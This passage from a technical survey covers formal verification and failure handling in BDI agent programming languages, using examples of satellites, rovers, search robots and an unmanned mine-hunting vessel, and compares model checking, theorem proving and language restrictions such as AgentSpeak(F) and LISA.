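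The satellite software that Dennis and colleagues examined is a better test of the method, because its developers had not written it with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation. It has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one ruptures. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course.

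Model checking still found gaps. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if it learned that a thruster had broken after it had already aborted the manoeuvre, or if a thruster broke again after a repair. The researchers added plans for these cases. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) mentions another fault, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while recovering from a broken fuel line could end up trying to reach two places at once.

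The table gives some of the results, obtained on a dual-core laptop. The first three rows are for a single satellite, and the rest are for a software agent that assigns positions to four satellites.

| Property | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thruster faults: if planning and moving always succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Faults in thruster x only: the same, if switching fuel lines always works and no fault forces an abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
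| Faults in any thruster: if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all satellites respond, a square formation always eventually becomes a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

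### What makes the search grow

The number of possible perceptions accounts for much of the increase in the first three rows. Without thruster faults, the satellite can receive two items of information, so there are at most 4 combinations after each action. With faults in one thruster, there are four items and up to 16 combinations, and with faults in all three, eight items and up to 256. Even then, the researchers considered only one of the eight values that a satellite's position can take.

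The property matters too, because the checker has to track the automaton's state as well as the agent's. To prove that the satellite recovers from faults in any of its thrusters, Dennis and colleagues needed an assumption about repairs for each thruster, but the resulting automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time. The proof in the second row therefore covers only faults in thruster x. In a separate program where three agents bid for a task, the number of states ranged from 79 to 294 depending only on the property being checked.

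Adding agents makes checking harder still. In small auctions and task-sharing programs, Dennis and colleagues found that the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. To avoid searching every combination of the agents' states, they check each agent alone and combine the results by logic. For the satellites, they checked the leader on the assumption that every follower eventually reports that it is in position. They separately checked that a follower does send this report, provided that its own planning and movement succeed. The two results can be combined if messages arrive intact, but this approach does not cover an unknown agent that sends false reports.

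Each state is also slow to compute, because a single step by the agent involves many Java instructions. Dennis and colleagues compared their tool, AJPF, with earlier work on two robots that collect and burn rubbish. Spin, a general-purpose model checker, had checked one property of these robots in 65 seconds, covering 333,413 states, or about 5,100 a second. AJPF needed only 23,655 states for the same property but took 9 hours, which is less than one state a second.

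Spin is fast, but it requires a translation of the agent program into its own modelling language. Each BDI language needs its own translation scheme, and an error in the scheme would undermine the proof. A modern computer would improve on the old timings but would not remove the exponential growth, so even a much faster checker might handle only a few more sensors or agents.

### A guarantee about beliefs

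None of these proofs involves a model of space, a road or a collapsed building. Dennis and colleagues see this as a strength, since any such model would contain assumptions that users could not easily find. They replace the usual safety requirement that nothing bad ever happens with one about the agent's beliefs:

```
G ¬bad      becomes      G B(¬bad)
```

They read the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, that sentence corresponds to G ¬B(bad), which is weaker. An agent whose sensor reports nothing satisfies the weaker formula, just as it satisfies the plan condition `not radiation(high)`, but it fails the stronger one. The cruise-control property is of the stronger kind because it requires the agent to believe `safe` before the car accelerates, so the car does not accelerate if the sensor reports nothing.

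Fisher, Dennis and Webster put the aim in terms of choice. The agent should never deliberately choose something that it believes will lead to a bad situation. They express this as

```
B(p → F bad) → ¬I(p)
```

which means that if the agent believes achieving p would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend p. It is a reasonable principle, but AJPF cannot check it in this general form. Its belief operator accepts only simple facts, such as `safe`, and not predictions about what a course of action will lead to. In practice, someone has to pick out each dangerous action and state which belief must accompany it. If a rover's program contains no belief about the temperature of its brakes, no proof of this kind will stop it from overheating them.

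Their work on unmanned aircraft shows what this involves. With colleagues, they took three of the UK's Rules of the Air and wrote them as formulas about an agent's beliefs:

- If the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right.
- If the agent believes that it is making a navigational turn near an aerodrome, and does not believe that it has instructions to the contrary, it does not believe that its direction is to the right.
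- If the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

AJPF verified all three for an agent flying in a simulated environment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that writing the rules this way can also expose conflicts between them. For instance, an aircraft might be turning near an aerodrome, with no special instructions, when another approaches head-on. The first formula requires the agent to believe that it is heading right, and the second forbids that belief. The agent can satisfy both only if it never holds all the relevant beliefs together, perhaps because it stops treating the turn as navigation once it sees the other aircraft.

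### When the belief is false

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a case in which the proof holds and harm can still follow. A robot is searching for survivors after an earthquake. In the version that Dennis and colleagues checked, it works through a grid of three squares by three. AJPF verified this property:

```
G (B(can_leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty)))
```

The robot believes that it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Suppose a survivor is in the middle square, under rubble that blocks the sensor. The robot enters the square, perceives nobody and records it as empty. After doing the same in the other eight squares, the robot uses its reasoning rule to conclude that the whole area is empty, and it leaves the survivor behind.

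The checker followed every combination of perceptions, so it explored this run, and every state in the run satisfies the property. It found no violation because nothing in the search represented the survivor's actual location.

False beliefs can come from an agent's program as well as from its sensors. A second robot in the same scenario, which lifts rubble, has a plan that sends the command to move to a square and then immediately records the belief that the robot is there. If its wheels slip and it doesn't reach the square, it will still believe that it did.

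Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not consider the searching robot incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. They want to distinguish an agent that causes harm knowingly from one that does so by mistake, as people do when they judge one another. They also compare agents with pilots. An aviation safety case usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Developers can inspect how an agent makes its choices, which they can't do with a pilot, so they can prove the equivalent property of an agent instead of assuming it.

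This distinction helps an engineer decide whether to fix the plans or the sensor, but it does not change what happens to the survivor.

### Combining the agent with the rest of the system

Model checking covers the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis covers the control system that carries them out, and testing covers the hardware in the real world. The results then become premises in a larger proof.

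The search robot shows how such a proof goes. Model checking established that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world:

1. The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as one.
2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it really is there.
3. The human stays in one square.

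Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the model-checking result, it eventually believes it is in the human's square. By the second assumption it really is there, and by the third so is the human. The first assumption then implies that the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot must at some moment believe it sees the human, and by the first assumption it is then in the human's square. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the argument for the three-by-three grid.

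Rubble that blocks the sensor violates the first assumption, and a survivor who crawls to another square violates the third. The proof doesn't rule out either case, but its assumptions are explicit, so an operator can decide whether to believe them.

For the cruise control, Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars avoid collisions if their controllers follow a formula for the safe distance between them. The formula allows for the follower's reaction time and for hard braking by the car in front. AJPF then verified that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance to be safe, whatever its other goals. Together, the two results rule out a collision as long as the system calculates `safe` correctly and the real cars behave as the equations describe.

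Assumptions such as "the sensor is always right" are rarely true, and a proof in ordinary logic can't use an assumption that is true only 98% of the time. Suppose that when radiation is high, a rover's sensor wrongly reports it as low in 2% of readings, and that these errors are independent. A proof that the rover drives only when it believes radiation is low still holds. But over 50 such readings, the chance of at least one false "low" is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Dennis and colleagues want theorems that derive how often the agent stays safe from how often its sensors and actions succeed. As a first step, they have explored linking AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

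### Starting from the language definition: CAN and bigraphs

AJPF checks the behaviour of an interpreter, which may differ from the behaviour specified in the language's definition. When Dennis and colleagues implemented GOAL, another BDI language, they used a variant of its published rules and did not prove the two equivalent. In *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) start from the definition instead.

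Their language is the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which contains everything in AgentSpeak and adds steps that run concurrently, goals that describe a desired state, and built-in recovery from failure. Earlier translations of BDI languages into model checkers often left such features out. CAN represents recovery with the form P₁ ▷ P₂, which means "do P₁, and if it fails, do P₂". When the go-home agent picks the train, its intention becomes

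```
train plan ▷ go_home: (bicycle plan, bus plan)
```

The untried plans stay in the intention as backups, so the model includes the retrying that makes BDI agents so hard to test.

Archibald and colleagues translate each agent into a bigraph, a kind of diagram invented by Robin Milner that records which items lie inside others and which are linked. An agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans each have their own region. Reaction rules change the agent's state by replacing one pattern in the diagram with another, for example to remove a completed step from an intention. They prove that a finite sequence of reaction rules reproduces each rule of CAN. A tool called BigraphER applies the reaction rules repeatedly to find every reachable state, and can pass the result to a model checker.

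One limitation is that plans may not be recursive, since recursion could produce infinitely many states. This rules out the usual way of writing a loop, although a CAN program can express some loops as goals that the agent pursues repeatedly until a condition holds. Another limitation is that the proof applies to the definition of CAN, and the interpreter that runs a deployed agent could contain mistakes.

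In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues add a changing environment. Their example is a drone that patrols an area until it detects an object of interest and then returns to base. It is supposed to park in harsh weather to avoid damage. In the first design, the patrol ends as soon as the drone detects an object, and the drone then sets off for base without checking the weather, even if a storm begins at the moment of detection. The corrected design ends the patrol only when the drone has detected something and the weather is fair. It also allows the drone to pause on the way back.

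The analysis covers what the researchers call "all possible environments", but the designer has to specify how the environment can change. In the drone example, harsh weather always clears after the drone has waited, and never before. The method does not yet support partial observation, so it sets the agent's beliefs equal to the state of the environment each time the agent perceives. It can therefore expose a plan that ignores a storm, but not the effect of a sensor that fails to detect one. AJPF's random perceptions allow for a faulty sensor, but AJPF does not model the real weather to compare with the sensor's readings.

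### Proof without a search: GOAL

A third approach is to prove properties of a program without exploring its states. In 2007, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues published a framework for doing this with programs written in GOAL. The language suits such proofs because its definition is short. As Dennis and colleagues summarise it, an agent's state is a set of beliefs and a set of goals, and its program is a set of conditional actions. The agent may take an action if the condition holds and the action is possible in the current state. The action changes the agent's beliefs, and the agent then drops any goal it believes it has achieved.

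A simple proof of a safety property shows that the property holds at the start and that no action can break it. Consider a rover whose camera needs a closed shutter whenever the rover is inside a radioactive cell. Its program has four conditional actions, each of which changes the belief that its name suggests:

```
if true               then close_shutter
if B(shutter_closed)  then enter_cell
if B(in_cell)         then leave_cell
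if not B(in_cell)     then open_shutter
```

The property is B(in_cell) → B(shutter_closed). It holds at the start, when the rover is outside, and none of the rover's four actions can break it. Closing the shutter keeps it true. Entering the cell does too, because the condition on that action requires the shutter to be closed already. After the rover leaves, it no longer believes that it is in the cell, so the property holds whether the shutter is open or closed. The rover opens the shutter only when it does not believe it is in the cell. The property therefore holds throughout every run, regardless of the number or order of actions.

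The order matters because GOAL's definition does not specify how the agent picks among the available actions. A proof of this kind remains valid whichever selection rule a programmer later adds. It also scales well. For a rover that visits a thousand cells, a variable can stand for the cell, so the same four arguments are enough.

If the programmer forgot the condition on opening the shutter, the fourth argument would fail and show which line is faulty. But an argument can also fail when the program is correct, because the method considers every state in which the property holds, including states the program could never reach. An action might break the property in one of those. Someone then has to find a stronger property that excludes such states, which takes skill. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking partly for this reason, noting that theorem proving is only partly automatic and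 usually needs an expert.

Perception is a problem here too, because the definition above assumes that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs. If a sensor can report at any time that the shutter has jammed open, the property no longer holds, and no program could make it hold. The programmer can require only that when the rover believes it is in the cell and does not believe the shutter is closed, it either tries to close the shutter or leaves. The four conditions already guarantee this, since they rule out the other two actions. They do not guarantee that the rover will ever leave, because the program allows it to keep trying to close the jammed shutter forever.

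## Restricting the language so that proof becomes easier

AgentSpeak's definition is longer than GOAL's, and an AgentSpeak agent can accumulate beliefs, events and unfinished plans without limit, which makes an exhaustive search impossible. One remedy is to remove features from the language until the search becomes possible, or fast enough to be useful.

### A finite version of AgentSpeak

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) restricted AgentSpeak to a finite-state variant called AgentSpeak(F). A tool translates AgentSpeak(F) programs into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, a later overview by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, lists the language features they removed or limited.

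The main removal is nested terms. In AgentSpeak(F), the arguments of a belief must be plain constants or variables. If a program could also use terms such as `after(after(wp1))`, a plan that kept adding another `after` would create a new belief each time. Without nesting, ten constants and a predicate with two arguments give only 100 possible beliefs. (They still give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of beliefs, so a finite search can be far too long to finish.)

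The programmer also sets nine limits for each program:

| Limit on | Why it is needed |
| --- | --- |
| beliefs held at once; beliefs with the same predicate | the belief base needs a fixed size |
| events waiting | events can arrive faster than the agent handles them |
| plan instances in all intentions together | plans can keep posting subgoals |
| actions waiting for the environment; messages waiting for the agent | these queues can grow without end |
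| arguments per predicate; conditions per context; variables per plan | the program text already fixes these, but Promela needs the numbers |

If a run exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and Spin stops, so a limit that is too low interrupts the check rather than producing a false proof. However, the limits rule out some ordinary programs, such as a patrol plan that posts its own goal again before it has finished. Each lap leaves an unfinished copy of the plan behind, so the program eventually exceeds any limit.

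Other restrictions come from the translator and have little to do with finiteness. For instance, a plan cannot post the goal `!choose_route(R)` and read the answer from R afterwards. The programmer has to store the answer as a belief and look it up.

The translation also fixes choices that AgentSpeak leaves open. By default it takes events in order of arrival, plans in source order and intentions in rotation. This removes branches from the search, but the result applies only to an interpreter that makes the same choices. If no plan applies to an event, the model discards the event, whereas Jason would report a failed goal. Archibald and colleagues point out that simplified encodings like this one lack failure recovery. Checking the model with Spin is therefore easier partly because it omits the retries that multiply an agent's paths.

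In 2003, Bordini and colleagues used the method to verify properties of a simulated auction. The user has to write the environment in Promela by hand.

### LISA: changing the reasoning cycle

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, change how the agent itself runs by simplifying Jason into the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA).

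| | Jason | LISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | separate from beliefs; a plan waits for its subgoal | ordinary beliefs that the agent gives itself |
| Events handled per cycle | one | all |
| Steps taken per cycle | one step of one intention | the next step of every intention |
| Choices made by code outside the program | message, event, plan and intention | plan |
| Beliefs | can have arguments, and can be true, false or absent | true-or-false variables |
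| Logical rules | used only when testing contexts | can add or remove beliefs, and so trigger plans |

LISA also runs only one copy of a plan at a time and accepts only messages from a fixed list. Lower-level code turns any other message into a single belief that an unknown message has arrived.

Advancing all intentions together reduces the number of states because the checker no longer has to consider every possible interleaving. Two plans of five steps each have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of progress if the agent can advance them in any order, but only 6 if they start and advance together. Plans that wait for slow actions will fall out of step, so the saving is smaller in practice. A simple rotation, as in AgentSpeak(F), would visit only 11 of the 36 combinations, so a fixed order gives much of the benefit without a new architecture.

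In *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, Izzo (2017) argues that Jason's choices of message, event and intention matter little, because they only decide what the agent handles first. That may be true of a survey mission, but a rover that handles a radiation alarm three cycles late keeps driving in the meantime. LISA avoids this delay, but it allows two plans to issue contradictory commands in the same cycle. Izzo's example is "go left" and "go right", and he uses the model checker to find out whether this can happen.

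### From a LISA program to a PRISM model

The translator produces a model for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. In theory, the agent's state at the end of cycle *t* has three parts:

```
s[t] = { B[t], E[t], λ[t] }
```

B[t] is the set of current beliefs, E[t] is the set of current events, and λ[t] records which step each plan has reached. With finitely many beliefs and plans of fixed length, there are finitely many states.

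The programmer supplies the probabilities. For example, when the agent asks its operators for instructions, the program might give a 60% chance of "continue" and a 40% chance of "abort", with a reply expected in five cycles, give or take two. In the PRISM model, the reply then has a 20% chance of arriving in the third cycle. If none has come, the chance rises by 20 percentage points each cycle, until a reply is certain in the seventh.

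If the agent never has to choose between plans, the model is a Markov chain, in which every change of state has a known probability. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process, which also contains choices without probabilities. PRISM can then calculate the lowest and highest probability of an outcome across all ways of making those choices. If the highest probability of harm is low enough, the risk is acceptable however the agent selects its plans.

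The translator is a text-processing script that runs in tens of milliseconds. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, also produce models for PRISM and Spin, but they first explore the program with Agent Java PathFinder, a step that Izzo considers too slow.

### A vessel that looks for mines

Izzo and colleagues tested LISA on a simulated unmanned vessel that searches for sea mines along parallel tracks. If the sea becomes too rough, the vessel parks and waits for instructions. If it has missed part of a block, it can go back at once or carry on and return to it at the end. The program has ten plans, four kinds of perception and four actions.

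They wrote one version that leaves the choice about missed areas open and another with extra conditions that settle it. For each, PRISM calculated the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps, on a dual-core laptop. (Each reasoning cycle takes two steps in the model, so this is 50 cycles.)

| | Choice left open (decision process) | No choice (Markov chain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
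| States | 270,268 | 157,072 |
| Transitions | 420,431 | 231,148 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to answer the query | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Memory | 10.0 MB | 3.5 MB |
| Probability of completion | 0.6357 | 0.6389 |

Leaving the choice open increases the number of states by 72% but takes no longer to check. On this evidence, the programmer gains little by writing the extra conditions. Both versions are LISA programs, however, so the comparison doesn't measure how much easier LISA programs are to check than Jason programs. Izzo and colleagues say the new cycle drastically reduces the number of states, but they give no figure. The interleaving argument does make some reduction plausible.

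Further queries in the thesis show that "continue" and "abort" never arrive together. The program also records an error when incompatible beliefs are true at once, such as being parked and driving. In the Markov chain, the probability of such an error within 100 steps is 0.67, which Izzo attributes to a likely fault in the program's logic. Since the probability of completing the mission in that time is 0.64, at least 31% of runs both finish the mission and contain an error. The error query is a better argument for the method than the completion figure, because it exposed a problem that counting completed missions would not have revealed.

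The probabilities deserve little weight. Izzo chose the action probabilities arbitrarily, as a proof of concept. The listing in the thesis gives a probability of 0.1 that the sea becomes too rough, and the listing in the later paper gives 0.5, yet the two works report the same results.

### Consulting the model before acting

PRISM spends most of its time building the model, and can then answer many queries about it. It can also start from any state, so a running agent could use its current beliefs as the starting state and compute what is likely to happen next.

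Izzo and colleagues propose two ways to use this. A separate routine could run fixed queries and turn the answers into beliefs, such as a belief that the mission will probably need more fuel than remains. Alternatively, the plan selection function could query the model about each applicable plan and pick the one most likely to succeed.

*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* gives an example of such a decision. A vessel has to explore two areas, A and B, one block at a time. Exploring a block uses one unit of fuel in good weather and two in bad. The trip out from base and each crossing between the areas use one unit. Suppose each area has five blocks, the tank holds 15 units, the trip home also uses one unit, and each block has a 10% chance of bad weather. The vessel reaches A and finds bad weather there and good weather in B.

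- If it stays, the first block costs one extra unit. Nine blocks remain, and the vessel can afford bad weather in one of them. The chance of finishing is 0.9⁹ + 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 77%.
- If it leaves for B, it has to cross back later, which also costs one extra unit. But ten blocks remain, and the weather may have changed by the time it arrives. The chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 74%.

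Both figures assume that the agent makes no further unplanned crossings. The agent should stay, though a programmer writing a context condition might well have told it to seek better weather.

This safeguard has limits. The selection function ranks the plans that apply, so if all of them are dangerous it will still pick one, unless the programmer adds a threshold for refusing. It also chooses before the plan starts, so it can't deal with danger that arises halfway through. A two-second query may take longer than a reasoning cycle, in which case Izzo suggests suspending the decision until the answer arrives. He had done only preliminary tests of run-time checking.

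### What the programmer gives up

The loss of goals affects LISA programs most. A LISA plan cannot post a subgoal and wait for it, but Izzo says that the programmer can get the same effect by copying the subgoal's actions into the plan. That works when the subgoal has one plan, but when it has several, the programmer needs a copy for each combination. The 62-action program from the path counts has 42 plans, which become 128 plans of 13 actions each when copied out in full. The agent then has to choose among them at the start, before it knows what conditions it will meet. The programmer can avoid the copying by having plans trigger one another through beliefs, but then has to keep track of which plan is waiting for which.

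The restriction also leaves recovery from failure to the programmer. An action's outcome is recorded as a belief, and in the PRISM model a plan moves to its next step as soon as any outcome arrives, including failure. If a rover's plan is to close the camera shutter and then enter the cell, the rover would still enter after the shutter had jammed, unless the programmer wrote something to interrupt the plan.

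The silent radiation sensor is a problem again when beliefs can only be true or false. LISA has no explicit negative beliefs and treats an absent belief as false, so the programmer has to add another belief, such as `radiation_confirmed_low`, to separate a low reading from no reading. Izzo's thesis is inconsistent about where the distinction between absent and false beliefs is lost. According to one chapter, LISA drops it, but according to the conclusion, the running agent keeps it and only the PRISM model drops it. If the conclusion is right, the model treats a low reading and no reading as the same even when the agent can distinguish them.

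Some of the complexity moves into code that PRISM does not check. The vessel's program has no beliefs about individual tracks or obstacles, because separate routines generate waypoints and avoid collisions. The 2016 paper recommends this arrangement. An action such as "go to area A" can activate several lower-level behaviours that compete to set the speed and direction, which avoids many nested conditions in the agent program. The model represents all of this as one action and its reported outcome, so a proof about the agent does not cover collisions.

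### Does the model match the program?

Archibald and colleagues note that the translation into Promela came without a proof. Izzo and colleagues prove that a suitable probabilistic model of each LISA program exists, but they do not prove that their script produces it, and the published code gives reason to doubt that it does.

By LISA's definition, a plan starts in response to a change, such as the new belief that the vessel has finished a block. The PRISM code tests only whether that belief is currently true. Suppose the sea is rough when the vessel finishes a block, and some areas were missed. The plan for going back requires a calm sea, so the agent discards the event. In the PRISM model, the plan can still start when the sea calms down if the belief remains, so PRISM can count a return trip that the agent, as defined, would never make.

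The theorem about Markov chains also needs a stronger condition. Requiring that no two plans have the same trigger and context doesn't ensure that the agent never has to choose between plans. For example, the train and bicycle plans for going home have different contexts, but both apply on a dry day when a train is due. According to Izzo, the translator gives PRISM a choice only between plans with identical conditions, so the agent in the model would set off by train and by bicycle at once.

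One way to run a LISA program is to compile it into a modified Jason, which again takes one step per cycle. Izzo accepts that this loses the parallel execution but says the model remains valid if the programmer does not change Jason's selection functions. He gives no proof. Such an agent can reach states in which one plan is a step ahead of another, and a model with simultaneous steps omits these states.

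### Who has to accept the restriction

A restriction built into a language applies to everyone who programs in it, whether or not they need it. Suppose a rover can do harm only by driving, and most of its plans concern reports and maintenance. In LISA, the programmer has to write even the reporting plans without subgoals, although no safety property refers to them.

A restriction limits the programmer less if it is optional. LISA programmers can rule out choices between plans to get a smaller model, but they can still use PRISM if they don't. The numerical limits in AgentSpeak(F) are similar, since the programmer sets them for each check and can raise them. Bordini and colleagues also have a slicing algorithm, which removes parts of the model that cannot affect the property being checked. With it, the rover's programmer could leave elaborate reporting plans out of a check on driving, as long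 as those plans don't affect how the rover drives.

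## What programmers must write to handle failure and danger

A programmer who keeps the full language has to build the safeguards out of plans. Suppose a rover must inspect barrel B and must never drive on through high radiation. In Jason, a cautious programmer might write:

```
+!inspect(B) : radiation(low)
   <- drive_to_door(B);
      ?radiation(low);
      drive_to_barrel(B);
      ?radiation(low);
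      scan(B).
```

The context condition requires a positive belief that the radiation is low, so a sensor that reports nothing blocks the plan. The interpreter tests this condition only once, so the programmer repeats it before each later step as a *test goal*, written with a question mark.

BDI languages handle a failed test differently. According to de Silva and colleagues, a failed test in Jason can trigger a plan to make the tested condition true, such as asking another agent for a reading. If there is no such plan, the inspection fails. In 2APL, another BDI language, the plan waits until the test succeeds, so the same line of code could leave a rover waiting in a radioactive doorway.

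Even with these checks, a new reading can arrive between a test and the next step. Nothing checks the radiation during a drive, so the programmer has to divide long drives into short ones. Stricter conditions also leave the agent without an applicable plan in more situations.

### Keeping a condition true

A maintenance goal can have a guard condition, which makes the agent act when the state it should preserve is about to be lost. For radiation, the right guard depends on how fast the level rises. If the limit is 100 units, the level can rise by 5 units a second, and the rover needs 8 seconds to get clear, the guard should be set at 60 units (100 − 5 × 8).

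A Jason programmer can get this effect with an ordinary plan:

```
+radiation(R) : R > 60 & not retreating
   <- +retreating;
      .drop_intention(inspect(_));
      stop;
      !retreat;
      -retreating.
```

Dropping the inspection prevents it from competing with the retreat. The plan needs `stop` because dropping an intention does not cancel a command the motors have already received. The belief `retreating` prevents each new reading above 60 from starting another retreat.

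The belief `retreating` also creates a hazard. If `!retreat` fails and no other plan handles the failure, the interpreter drops this intention before its last step can remove the belief. The belief then stays in the database, and the plan never applies again.

Some languages offer more direct support. PRS has "active preserve" goals, which keep one condition true while the agent pursues another goal. In PRS, CAN and Jadex (another BDI platform), a goal can have a failure condition, and the interpreter drops the goal when that condition becomes true. The programmer doesn't have to write code to drop the goal, but the rover still needs a plan for getting out of the radiation.

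### Automatic retry in JACK and CAN

If the corridor route to a barrel fails, JACK and CAN try another applicable plan without help from the programmer. If none is left, the plan that posted the goal fails too, and the interpreter looks for alternatives one level up, continuing to the top goal if necessary. Any plan that the programmer adds later becomes a backup for the others. (This is the retrying that makes the number of possible paths so large.)

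Safety depends partly on when an agent tests its plans' context conditions. JACK can test them as soon as a goal arrives and store the plans that pass. If the corridor route later fails, the agent may try a stored plan that uses a ramp, although the ramp may have flooded since the test. CAN tests the conditions again after the failure, so it can reject the ramp plan if the ramp has flooded.

As de Silva and colleagues describe it, CAN doesn't reconsider a plan once any instance of it has failed, while JACK excludes only the failed instance. If one plan covers ten unchecked barrels and the scan of the first fails, CAN would not try that plan on the other nine. De Silva and colleagues mention a more complete scheme, in which the interpreter would also reconsider a failed plan once the cause of the failure had gone, for example after someone opened a locked door.

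Trying another plan does not undo the effects of the first. If the first plan fails while the rover's arm is extended, the rover starts up the ramp with the arm still out, unless the ramp plan begins by retracting it. JAM, an older platform, lets the programmer attach a cleanup procedure to each plan. The procedure runs without interruption, so no other intention can move the rover while the arm folds. But it cannot post subgoals, so it cannot choose between several ways of folding the arm.

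### Failure plans in Jason

Jason leaves recovery to the programmer, whose failure plan can clean up, ask for help, give up or try again. The obvious way to try again is to re-post the goal:

```
+!reach(B) <- drive_corridor(B).
+!reach(B) <- drive_ramp(B).
-!reach(B) <- !reach(B).
```

If debris blocks the corridor, the first plan fails, the failure plan re-posts the goal, and both routes are applicable again. By default the interpreter takes the first one, so the rover goes back to the corridor. It will do this until its battery runs out, without ever trying the ramp.

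In the generic execution cycle that Winikoff and Cranefield give, the interpreter keeps a set of plans it has tried and removes them from the applicable ones. With *n* plan instances, it makes at most *n* attempts. A Jason programmer can keep the same record as beliefs:

```
+!reach(B) : not tried(corridor,B) <- +tried(corridor,B); drive_corridor(B).
+!reach(B) : not tried(ramp,B)     <- +tried(ramp,B); drive_ramp(B).
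-!reach(B) : not tried(corridor,B) | not tried(ramp,B) <- !reach(B).
```

The failure plan also needs a condition. Without one, once both routes had failed, the goal would fail for lack of an applicable plan and the failure plan would re-post it forever. The programmer must also delete the records when the attempt is over, or the rover will not try either route the next day. Adding a third route means editing the failure plan, which loses some of the modularity that makes BDI programs attractive. Jason's standard retry pattern is more concise, but the programmer has to know about it and use it.

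### Repair rules in 2APL

2APL and its predecessor 3APL let the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. In simplified notation, a rule might be:

```
drive_corridor(B); Rest  <-  ramp(open) | drive_ramp(B); Rest
```

If the corridor drive fails and the ramp is open, the interpreter replaces the failed step and keeps the remaining steps (`Rest`), so a repair can resume in the middle of a plan. A Jason failure plan responds to the goal that failed, so the programmer normally has to record how far the agent got in the old plan to resume from there.

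A repair rule may match more plans than its author had in mind. For example, a rule that skips `close_shutter` whenever it fails may be sensible in a plan for calibrating the camera, but it would also match a plan that closes the shutter before entering a radioactive cell. Winikoff and Cranefield left repair rules out of their path counts because the rules can be so arbitrary that no general formula covers them.

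| Language | When a plan fails | What the programmer gains | What the programmer can forget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JACK, CAN | the interpreter tries another plan | recovery without extra code | to clean up after the failed plan |
| Jason | the interpreter posts a failure event | a free choice of response | the failure plan, or the record of plans tried |
| 2APL, 3APL | a rule rewrites the plan | repair of one step, keeping the rest | that the rule may match other plans |

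### Transactions beneath the plans

In 2001, a group of database researchers argued that BDI agents had problems with concurrency, recovery and predictability, and that programmers should not have to hardwire fault tolerance into individual plans. They proposed a design with an upper layer that would use agent techniques to decide what to do and a lower layer that would carry out the decisions using established database methods.

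The central method is the *transaction*, a group of operations of which either all take effect or none do. Concurrency control ensures that transactions running at the same time give the same result as if they had run one after another in some order. Suppose two of a rover's intentions check that its arm is free and then both start to use it. If checking and claiming the arm formed one transaction, the second intention's check would fail.

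Database recovery methods are harder to apply to agents. If an intention fails halfway, the lower layer could restore the agent's earlier beliefs but not the rover's earlier position. A programmer still has to write the plan that drives the rover back, and no plan can undo effects such as radiation exposure.

### The mistakes that programmers make

The best counts of how often programmers get this kind of code wrong come from students. *Novice Programmers’ Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs* (Winikoff, 2014) examined 55 programs that first-year undergraduates at Delft wrote for an assignment. Each program controlled an agent that searches rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them in a given order. Four programs would not run. Winikoff put the other 51 through more than 7,300 tests, and 41 of those programs (80%) failed at least one.

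He counted a program as correct if it delivered the required blocks in every test, even if it also delivered unwanted ones, which is a looser standard than a safety requirement would have been.

Most of the faulty programs were close to correct. Five needed more than ten simple edits to the code and were set aside. Of the remaining 36, three quarters needed six edits or fewer. But one small fault can have several effects. For example, if the condition on a rule is too weak, the agent may record a false belief and adopt the wrong goal at the same time.

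GOAL programs are also prone to endless loops. A Jason plan runs once each time its goal is posted, but a GOAL rule has no trigger and can run again in every cycle while its condition holds. If its actions change nothing, it may run forever. Jason programmers recreate this problem if they re-post a failed goal without recording which plans the agent has tried.

These programmers were beginners who each wrote about 225 lines in one language, with nothing dangerous at stake, so their 80% fault rate is weak evidence about professional engineers. There is less evidence for other BDI languages. Cunha, Cirilo and Lucena argue in *Towards a fault model for BDI agents* that testers need a model of typical faults, but they leave building one to future work.

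Another approach is to insert faults deliberately and see whether a set of tests catches them. This is called mutation testing, and Huang, Alexander and Clark (2014), in *Mutation Testing for Jason Agents*, applied it to Jason. They defined 24 ways to alter a program and built a tool that carries out 13 of them. Several match mistakes that would disable the rover's safeguards:

| Alteration | Possible effect on the rover |
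| --- | --- |
| delete a plan's context condition | it sets out whatever the radiation |
| delete a step | it skips a radiation check |
| swap two neighbouring steps | it drives first and checks afterwards |
| change a trigger from a lost goal to a new goal | a failure plan becomes an ordinary plan |

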